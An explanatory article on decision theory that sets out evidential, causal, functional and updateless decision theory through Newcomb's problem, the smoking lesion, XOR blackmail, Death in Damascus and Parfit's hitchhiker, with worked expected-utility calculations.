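# Functional and Updateless Decision Theory, and Whether Consistency Should Govern Choice

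## Expected utility, Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory are two accounts of rational choice. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the theory of artificial agents, have developed them since 2009 for situations in which somebody predicts or copies the agent making the choice. These situations are called Newcomb-like problems, after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. The two standard theories in philosophy, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), give opposite answers to that puzzle, and the newer theories grew out of dissatisfaction with both. Defenders of the newer theories often appeal to consistency, arguing that an agent should not follow a rule it would want to replace, or make plans it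 will later refuse to carry out. Critics doubt that this kind of consistency gives anyone a reason to choose one option over another.

All of these theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities belong in the calculation.

### Utility, credence and the exam

An agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it. Her credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She gives utility 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without study and −2 to failing without study. Her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by these credences:

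- Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study. She might instead argue that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she has more fun if she does not study. This is an argument from dominance. One option dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world. The argument fails here because studying changes how likely the states are. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, and much depends on what "independent" means.

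The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a coin example to distinguish two meanings of independence. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads. This is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although the first toss has no effect on the second. The tosses are therefore causally independent but not probabilistically independent. Defenders of EDT want the states in a decision problem to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while defenders of CDT ask only for causal independence.

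Conditioning is the standard way to learn from evidence. When an agent learns A, her new credence in S is P(S | A), the probability of S given A, which equals P(S and A) divided by P(A). For example, an agent draws balls without replacement from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Her prior is the credence she holds before an observation. Before the first draw, her prior that the second ball will be red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so her credence becomes 4/9.

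An act is what the agent does on one occasion, such as taking an umbrella this morning. A policy assigns an act to every observation she might make, such as taking the umbrella if the sky is grey and leaving it at home if the sky is clear. With two possible skies and two acts, there are four policies, including two that ignore the sky. Choosing the best policy in advance usually leads to the same result as looking at the sky first and then choosing the best act. The results can differ when other people respond to the policy itself.

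### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem first appeared in print in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent has enormous confidence in a being's power to predict her choices. She faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or take both, and she keeps whatever she takes. If the being predicted that she would take only the opaque box, the opaque box holds $1,000,000. If it predicted that she would take both, the opaque box is empty. She knows all this, but not what the being predicted.

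| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, specifies the details that matter. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The predictor can observe the agent and her history but cannot see the future. She plays only once, so she has no reputation to build, and she values only money, in proportion to the amount. The predictor is right with probability R, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

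Newcomb's problem also requires that nothing the agent knows about herself shifts her estimate of R. Neal illustrates this with a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students mostly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Even under EDT, she should then take both. For the puzzle to arise, the agent must therefore think that the predictor's good record over the whole population also applies to her, whichever way she chooses.

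### The evidential calculation

EDT says: choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a and s),

where the sum runs over the possible states s and U is utility. The agent treats her own act as a piece of evidence and asks how good the world looks in the light of it. (An act to which she gives credence 0 has no value on this formula, since she cannot condition on it.) In Newcomb's problem the states are the two possible predictions, and the formula gives:

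- V(one box) = R × $1,000,000
- V(two boxes) = R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2R × $1,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, or when R exceeds 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times as large, the threshold would rise to 0.55.

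People's intuitions may depart from EDT's formula when the predictor is less accurate. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, though EDT then values taking one box at $600,000 and taking both at $401,000. Neal, who favours taking both boxes himself, thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take one.

### The causal calculation

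CDT says: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Philosophers have written this down in several ways. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter of 1972 that the agent should use the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do a, then s would obtain", in place of the probability of s given a. David Lewis's version of 1981 uses what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Writing K for such a hypothesis, the value of an act is

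U(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a).

The weights are the agent's plain credences in the hypotheses, and they stay the same from one act to the next. In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter: the opaque box is full whatever she does, or it is empty whatever she does. Call her credence in the first p. Then:

- U(one box) = p × $1,000,000
- U(two boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes win by $1,000 for every value of p, and R does not appear in the comparison at all.

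The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation gives the same result. The agent draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act a, she sets the act variable to a, an operation written do(a), recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves every other variable unchanged. The contents of the opaque box are not downstream of her act, so their probability does not change. EDT maximises E(U | a) and CDT maximises E(U | do(a)), where E stands for expected value. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) interprets both quantities as population averages. E(U | a) is the average utility of the people who in fact do a, and E(U | do(a)) is the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made everybody do a.

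If the agent gives credence q to her taking one box, then p = qR + (1 − q)(1 − R). When R is 0.99, for example, an agent who is sure she will take both boxes has p = 0.01, and an agent who is sure she will take only one has p = 0.99.

| Expected payoff at R = 0.99 | One box | Two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT, agent expects to take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, agent expects to take one | $990,000 | $991,000 |
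| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The causal comparison uses two figures from the same row, so the probabilities for the opaque box's contents stay fixed. The evidential comparison uses the one-box figure from the second row and the two-box figure from the first. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but there is disagreement about whether an agent, while deciding, may let those probabilities vary with her choice when the choice does not affect the box.

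Neal argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to run an accurate simulation of the agent's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness (the view that a mind consists in what a system does, whatever the system is made of), the simulated agent could not tell that she was the simulation. The agent might therefore be the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the opaque box, in which case CDT would recommend taking only that box. The claim that CDT takes two boxes however accurate the predictor is thus assumes that the agent is certain the prediction has already been made, which is how nearly everyone reads the problem.

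### Who does better

In an argument for two-boxing that goes back to Nozick, a friend who wishes the agent well has looked inside the opaque box and can signal which option is better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice without receiving it, and it seems perverse to act against the advice of a better-informed friend.

One-boxers answer that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with $1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the two-boxer's reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but this is no reason to buy a business-class ticket. On this view, one-boxers leave richer because they had better options, and those who left with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

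That reply is effective against the claim that a particular one-boxer gained anything by leaving the $1,000 behind. It does not settle which rule one would want people to follow, a question Sjölander works out. Suppose a policy-maker can decide, perhaps through education, whether a population follows CDT and takes both boxes or follows EDT and takes one. Spreading CDT gains each person the $1,000 in the transparent box but costs each person $1,000,000 multiplied by Δ, the amount by which the change of theory raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. CDT is the better theory to spread only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor goes by age and schooling, and a change of theory does not affect the prediction, Δ is zero and CDT is better. If the predictor can detect how people reason, Δ will be far above 0.001.

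According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists may grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. To the people who developed the newer theories, that concession suggested that something was wrong with CDT.

### From Dai's post to functional decision theory

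In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X that records all its memories and sensory data, and it must return some output Y. Dai proposes that, for each possible Y, the algorithm work out how every program the agent cares about would run if any call to S, or to something logically equivalent, returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the best expected results. The theory came to be known as updateless because the agent never uses X to rule out possibilities and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The algorithm can still imitate ordinary learning. If it is rewarded for accurate forecasts about the urn of ten balls, it does best by answering 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 after a red one, the same answers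 that conditioning gives.

Dai changed the proposal in 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes this version. The agent computes the expected utility of every mapping before looking at any input, then follows the best one.

Dai had written partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had talked for some time about a "timeless" decision theory without publishing it. Yudkowsky responded within a week with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), where he proposed that agents choose as though they controlled the logical output of the abstract computation that their deliberation carries out. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast and the agent's act both depend on that output, so the agent prefers the output "one box". Yudkowsky published a longer treatment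 in 2010. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put a successor to this idea into the same notation as EDT and CDT. Their agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results, given that the predictor has in effect worked out the same function. They also name David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn among earlier philosophers with similar ideas.

These theorists share the aim of finding a rule that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep. Dai said he wanted a theory less prone to paradox, and in the discussion under his post he looked for an algorithm to which its programmer would never want to add an exception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect "the correct decision theory to endorse its own use", and they object that CDT's followers, given the chance, would modify themselves to stop using it in future problems. Some causal decision theorists accept that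 consequence and see no fault in it. Yudkowsky and Soares give more weight to another argument, that agents who follow their theory end up with more of what they want.

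## Cases that count against causal or evidential decision theory

Newcomb's problem alone is not enough to settle the choice between CDT and EDT, because each side thinks the other's answer is wrong. Philosophers have therefore looked for cases where a theory's advice is hard for even its supporters to accept. The smoking lesion and XOR blackmail count against EDT, Death in Damascus counts against CDT, and Parfit's hitchhiker counts against both. In all four cases, dollars stand for utility.

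### The smoking lesion

The philosopher Brian Skyrms described the smoking lesion problem in 1980. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and that also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, which gives these expected payoffs:

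| | She has the lesion | She does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Refrain | $10,000 | $990,000 |

CDT recommends smoking, since her act has no effect on whether she has the lesion and smoking is $1,000 better in both columns. EDT treats her act as evidence. If smokers are more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion by a margin m, smoking is evidence of an expected loss of m × $980,000, which outweighs the $1,000 of pleasure once m exceeds about 0.001. On a simple reading, EDT therefore recommends refraining. Nearly everyone thinks this is wrong, because she would give up a pleasure without protecting herself from anything.

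Defenders of EDT usually answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. An agent who notices this desire (the tickle) already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Among people who feel the tickle, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the lesion, so m is zero and EDT also recommends smoking.

The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey generalised this into a claim about every such case. Huttegger (2023) sets out Eells's reasoning in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A hidden cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. A reflective agent knows her beliefs and desires, so she already has any evidence about the hidden cause that her act could give her. Eells's argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, where it leads a follower of EDT to take both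 boxes. An evidentialist who wants the million therefore cannot accept the argument for every case.

Skyrms found that the argument overlooks what happens while the agent is still making up her mind. He supposed that she leans towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. In Newcomb's problem, let the gap be the difference between the probability of the million if she takes one box and its probability if she takes both. Taking one box has the higher value whenever the gap is above 0.001. Skyrms granted Eells and Jeffrey that the gap shrinks to nothing as she becomes certain of what she will do. An undecided agent starts with a wide gap, so she leans towards one box. Once the gap falls below 0.001, the extra $1,000 gives taking both boxes the higher value, and she leans back. She settles at being almost sure that she will take one box. Only an agent who was nearly certain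 of two-boxing from the start ends up doing what CDT recommends.

Huttegger drops one assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and finds plausible models of deliberation in which EDT and CDT come to agree. But the theories still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

Neal raises a different objection to the tickle defence. Suppose everybody wants to smoke and knows the facts about the lesion. If smokers still get cancer more often, the lesion must be affecting which decision rule people use, perhaps by inclining them towards CDT. The agent's desire to smoke is then no evidence that she has the lesion, but her decision to smoke is evidence that she will get cancer. Eells thought a common cause could not affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that decades of careful disagreement about Newcomb's problem show how easily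 people who are trying to be rational adopt different rules. He thinks the agent should smoke in this version too, and that people reach this judgement by thinking about causes and add the tickle defence afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the smoking lesion against EDT, but they concede that the problem is "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion for EDT to respond to. They recommend that philosophers abandon the case and rely on other cases themselves, in which self-knowledge does not help EDT.

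### XOR blackmail

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised XOR blackmail in 2015. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and highly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it only if exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".) The letter arrives. What happens to her in each case depends on what kind of agent she is:

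| | No termites | Termites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She would pay | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

Under EDT, she should pay, because given the letter, she is certain to have no termites if she pays the $1,000 and certain to have them if she refuses. Under CDT, she should refuse, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

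Refusing does better in the table. If the chance of termites is 1%, an agent who would refuse loses $10,000 on average, and an agent who would pay loses $10,990. The payer is just as likely to have termites, but the predictor writes to her only when her house is sound, so anyone who knows she follows EDT can collect $1,000 from her by sending her good news.

The tickle defence does not help. Her act is evidence about the termites because of the rule for sending letters, not because of a hidden cause of her choice, so the link remains however well she knows her own mind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she already knows she will. She avoids paying only if she gives it a probability of zero, since EDT assigns no value to an act she is certain not to perform.

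Their "cosmic ray problem" applies the same criticism to a choice with no predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she nearly always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence that a ray had struck her, so under EDT she should take the $1, which keeps her belief true. A follower of CDT takes the $100.

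### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published this case in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from very reliable predictions, that names a city for each person. If the man is in the city the book names for him, he dies. He can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, that the journey costs $1,000, and that the book is right 99% of the time, whichever city people choose.

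| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Under EDT, he should stay at home. He has a 1% chance of surviving whether he stays or goes, so staying is worth $10,000 and going is worth $9,000 after the fare.

Under CDT, his credence about which city the book names depends on where he expects to go. If he is sure that he will stay, he is 99% confident that the book names Damascus, so going to Aleppo is worth $989,000 and staying only $10,000. If he then decides to go, he becomes 99% confident that the book names Aleppo, so staying is worth $990,000 and going only $9,000. CDT recommends against each option as soon as he has settled on it.

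Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if, supposing the agent has decided to perform it, no other act has a higher expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable under CDT, since an agent who has decided to take one box would gain $1,000 by taking the other as well. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor going is ratifiable.

Some causal decision theorists reply that the man should not simply act on the credences he starts with. According to Huttegger, James Joyce holds that a fully rational decision must use all the information that deliberation can supply, including which way one is leaning. If the man adjusts his leaning as Skyrms described, this time using causal expected utility, he stops adjusting when his credence that he will go is about 0.4995. Staying and going then have equal causal expected utility, and CDT permits both.

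This makes the advice stable but has odd results. At the resting point, he values each option at about $499,500, yet he believes the book is right 99% of the time and so expects to end up with less than $10,000. CDT also permits him to pay $1,000 for a journey that doesn't change his chance of survival. Critics have used cases like this to build betting arguments against CDT. A causal decision theorist can reply that the problem lies in the situation, since whichever city the man chooses, he will have good reason to wish he had chosen the other.

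### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. To the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Suppose she has reached the city. CDT recommends not paying, because she is already safe and paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. Under EDT, she should not pay either, because she already knows she is in the city, and learning that she had lost $1,000 would be bad news. If she foresees this in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay. If she promises anyway, the driver will nearly always notice the lie and drive away.

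| | Driver takes her | Driver leaves her | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She would pay | 99%, loses $1,000 | 1%, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | 1%, loses nothing | 99%, loses $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

In the desert, a follower of either theory would gladly sign a contract that forced her to pay. Without one, she decides not to pay once she reaches the city, because both theories are updateful, meaning that their followers condition on everything they have observed before comparing their options. Once she conditions on being in the city, the possibility of dying in the desert no longer affects her decision.

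Many people feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The payoffs match the hitchhiker's, with a full box in place of a rescue, but most philosophers think that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust, and suggest that the debt to a rescuer adds a sense of moral obligation that is absent with the boxes. This weakens the hitchhiker as evidence against the standard theories, since someone may feel bound to pay out of gratitude or honesty, and not because paying best achieves her goals. Such motives are excluded by the stipulation that she cares only about the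 amounts in the table, but readers' intuitions may not follow it.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The case for the newer theories needs something firmer than intuition, and their defenders find it in the question that one-boxers have long put to two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Put as an argument, it has these steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT take one box and people who follow CDT take two.
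2. On average, those who take one box leave with far more money, and both sides can foresee this.
3. The difference is due to what they choose, and not to some separate advantage that one-boxers enjoy.
4. If the followers of one theory predictably get more of what they want than the followers of another, and the difference is due to what they choose, then the first theory is better for that problem.
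5. So CDT gives the wrong advice in Newcomb's problem.

The same reasoning counts against EDT in XOR blackmail and against both theories in Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed the theory that gives the best outcomes. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that loving parents should hide from their children.

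Step 2 depends on whose payoffs go into the average. Among people who receive the blackmail letter, those who pay are far better off than those who refuse, because none of the payers has termites. Among people who reach the city, those who refuse to pay the driver are $1,000 better off. The argument gives the results Yudkowsky and Soares want only if the average covers everyone who enters the problem, including those who never get a letter and those who die in the desert. An EDT follower holding the letter may ask why she should care how other people, or she herself in other circumstances, would have fared.

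Causal decision theorists dispute step 3 because they think one-boxers did better only because they had better options. Joyce argued in 1999 that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Neal compares the two-boxer with the smoker who has cancer. If a non-smoker asks, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?", the smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. Nobody thinks the health of non-smokers shows they chose well.

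People can be rewarded for following a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which says to choose the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could give a fortune to everyone who follows this rule and punish everyone else, but the followers' wealth would not be evidence of the rule's merits.

They reply that Newcomb's predictor is different because it does not reward agents for how they reason. A problem is fair if rewards depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on how she reaches her choice. More precisely, if two agents would do the same thing on every observation the problem could present to them, then swapping one for the other in a fair problem leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. The alphabet problem fails this test, because an agent who picks the same option for some other reason gets no fortune. Newcomb's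 problem passes if the prediction depends only on what the agent would do. To get the million, she only has to be someone who predictably takes one box, and the only thing that could stop her from taking one box is the decision theory she follows.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that one-boxing is like refraining from smoking. A follower of CDT would sign a binding contract to take one box if she could do so before the predictor made its forecast, because signing would make the million much more likely. She would turn down a binding contract to give up smoking, even before any cancer developed, because it would do nothing for her health. The two problems therefore differ in a way that matters by CDT's own standards.

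The rejoinder defeats the charge that the predictor rewards a way of thinking, but it does not establish step 4. A causal decision theorist can grant that the problem is fair and that being a one-boxer is profitable, and still say that nobody in front of the boxes becomes richer by leaving $1,000 behind. The contract worked by influencing the forecast, and it is too late to do that once the agent is facing the boxes. The remaining dispute is whether to judge an act by what it adds to the agent's situation or by how people who choose that way generally fare.

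### Newcomb problems that someone could stage

Neal asks how a real predictor would work, rather than an imaginary one whose fairness can simply be stipulated. His answer affects both whether the problem is fair and which choice is right. A predictor with present-day means could sort people into categories by birthplace, height, schooling or brain volume. It could then test a sample from each category, telling them (falsely, at that stage) that its record is already good, to find out how often they take one box. Suppose that 5% of people take one box in a category containing 80% of the population, and that 55% do in a category containing the other 20%. If the predictor always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller category, and forecasts it for a random 13.9% of the larger, it will be right 77% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. That is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts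 to recommend one box. If participants do not know their own category, each can reasonably take her own choice as evidence about the prediction.

Neal argues that she should take both boxes, starting from a simpler "impersonal" problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people are one-boxers, and leaves them all empty otherwise. A participant learns that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. If she thinks both possibilities equally likely and considers herself typical, she should be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and two at $201,000. Yet all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

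For prediction by category, he argues that the predictor succeeds because some shared influences, such as upbringing or reading, shaped both the participant's choice and the choices of the people in the sample. If she knew exactly what those influences were and how they worked, she should take both boxes, just as she should smoke if she knew whether she had the lesion. Since this holds for every possible set of influences, he concludes that she should also take both boxes when she does not know which set is real.

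An evidentialist one-boxer will reject the last step. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, points out that the agent's act is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns about the causes. She faces different decision problems before and after, and he sees nothing wrong with choosing differently in them. He says that insisting otherwise assumes that evidence without causal influence is irrelevant to choice, which is what the two sides dispute.

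Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to object. They distinguish a predictor that models the agent's reasoning from a merely statistical correlation, and a forecast based on height and birthplace looks more like the second. Such a predictor is also unfair by the definition above, because replacing a participant with someone from another category who would make the same choice changes the chance that the opaque box is full.

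A predictor that is right 99.99% of the time is a different matter, because Neal thinks it would have to simulate the participant. She cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, so his calculation under CDT gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. On balance, one box is better by

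1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

So on his view, CDT gives the right answer in both kinds of case, and the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is not evidence against CDT.

This result depends on several premises, and a one-boxer could accept the conclusion while rejecting most of them. Neal assumes that only a detailed simulation could reach such accuracy, that the simulation would be conscious, and that it would care about the real person's money. Without the last assumption, he agrees that CDT recommends taking both boxes. He would also treat an unconscious simulation just like prediction by category. None of this should matter to a follower of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model to be a set of notes on scratch paper, and care only whether it reliably gives the same answer as the agent's own reasoning. If an agent is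 certain that she is flesh and blood, and that an unconscious but excellent model of her has already determined the prediction, they think she still has sufficient reason to take one box, whereas Neal's version of CDT recommends taking both.

Neal doubts that anyone could measure and simulate a human brain this well, even in principle, because quantum mechanics rules out perfect copies and some decisions may depend on tiny details. If the participant were a program on an ordinary digital computer, it would be easy to copy and predict perfectly, but he sets that case aside as a different problem because it is unclear whether two runs of one program would be two conscious beings or one.

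### What it means for a theory to perform better

The argument about riches compares theories by results, but Sjölander complains that hardly anyone says which results should count. He quotes Joyce, who is "convinced that causal decision theory has it right here", and a paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares claiming that EDT gets Newcomb's problem right. Sjölander objects that neither gives a formal measure of success, and that without one such claims risk being mere opinion.

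His own measure is E(U(d)), the average utility a population would have if an outside intervention made everyone follow decision theory d. This measure underlies his question about what a policy-maker should teach. It is the same for every theory, whatever that theory tells its followers to maximise.

Sjölander also adds a theory to the contest. Where his versions of EDT and CDT use population averages, his "personal decision theory" tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility for herself in particular, by her own model of what would happen to her if she did it. He then makes two assumptions:

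- Followers of each theory are right about the quantity that their theory tells them to maximise.
- The theory a person follows affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose.

Under these assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. The first result holds because EDT and CDT each lead all their followers to choose the same act, and CDT picks the act that is best on average when everyone does it. To illustrate the second, suppose that smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, and that everyone who does what suits her gets a utility of 1 and everyone else gets 0. If everybody follows CDT, everybody smokes and the average utility is 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory each person does what suits her and the average is 1.

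The first assumption requires much more knowledge under personal decision theory than under its rivals. A follower of CDT needs to know an average, which she could learn from a good study. A follower of personal decision theory has to know how each act would turn out for her. That leaves her no uncertainty to reason about, so it is not surprising that people with this knowledge do best.

In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption fails if the predictor can detect which theory people follow, because the theory then affects what is in the box as well as what they do. The proof that personal decision theory is optimal no longer applies. Sjölander instead assumes that two theories that prescribe the same act lead to the same predictions, which is in effect a fairness requirement. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend taking two boxes, so they do equally well under this assumption.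 Whether they beat EDT still depends on Δ, the influence of the theory on the prediction, and the threshold is again 0.001. He adds that a theory that told people to choose at random, with the right probabilities, might do better than both.

When applied to Neal's impersonal problem, the measure gives a result that depends on when the policy-maker converts the population to EDT. If the conversion happens before the predictor's survey, everyone leaves with $1,000,000, whereas a population of two-boxers would leave with $1,000 each. If it happens after the survey, it costs everyone $1,000. A single participant always chooses after the survey, so she can agree with Sjölander about which theory a government should have taught her and still think she ought to take both boxes.

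## Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that recommends both taking a single box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion. Neither CDT nor EDT, on its standard reading, recommends both. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output with the best expected results, given that other people or machines may compute or predict the same function. This requires a kind of dependence that is broader than causation but narrower than correlation.

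### Subjunctive dependence

Two calculators of different makes, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, are adding 6288 and 1048. The Paris machine displays 7336. Anyone who sees this can be almost sure that the Tokyo machine also displays 7336, although neither machine affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence: two processes compute the same function, so if the output of one were different, the output of the other would be too.

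The two calculators would agree even without their common origin in human engineering. If aliens on the far side of the universe had discovered arithmetic for themselves and built a calculator, it would also display 7336.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator displays, a different display would lead her to write a different number. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. The calculators in Paris and Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

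In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator. A cosmic ray can make a calculator display the wrong number, and a predictor can be wrong 1% of the time, but such errors only weaken the link. In the smoking lesion problem, by contrast, nothing works out what the agent will decide.

### The three formulas

Under all three theories, the agent imagines how things would be for each option, works out the expected utility, and takes the best. Write x for what she has observed. The theories differ in the quantity she maximises:

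- EDT: E(U | x, act = a)
- CDT: E(U | x, do(act = a))
- FDT: E(U | do(F(x) = a))

F(x) is a node in her graph for the output of her decision function when she has observed x. As before, "do" means setting one node and recomputing only the nodes downstream of it.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What she needs | Probabilities | Probabilities and a graph of causes | Probabilities and a graph that also shows what depends on her function's output |
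| What she varies | Her act, as evidence | Her act, by intervention | The output of her function, by intervention |
| What moves with it | Everything correlated with the act | Everything the act causes | Everything that depends on the output, including the act |
| What she does with x | Conditions on it | Conditions on it | Uses it to pick the node |

The theories agree whenever the act's only correlations are with its own effects. They come apart when somebody predicts the agent.

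In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, the node's label also names her probabilities and her graph, because the output depends on both. Her model of the world therefore contains a node for the calculation she is carrying out. This circularity is harmless because she needs only a name for the output, not its value, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

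The formula can be used only once somebody has supplied the graph, which is the harder part. Pearl worked out how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable method for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory also intervenes on the output of a computation, but its agent conditions on her observations before comparing outputs, as followers of CDT do. The FDT formula drops that step, which makes it updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in Dai's theory, but they use the simpler formula because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

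### Newcomb, the lesion and the letter

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to the agent's act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the opaque box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. This error rate and the $1,000 in the transparent box stay fixed whichever value the agent gives F. She takes one box because setting F to "one box" gives the opaque box a 99% chance of being full and an expected payoff of $990,000, while setting F to "two boxes" lowers the chance to 1% and the expected payoff to $11,000.

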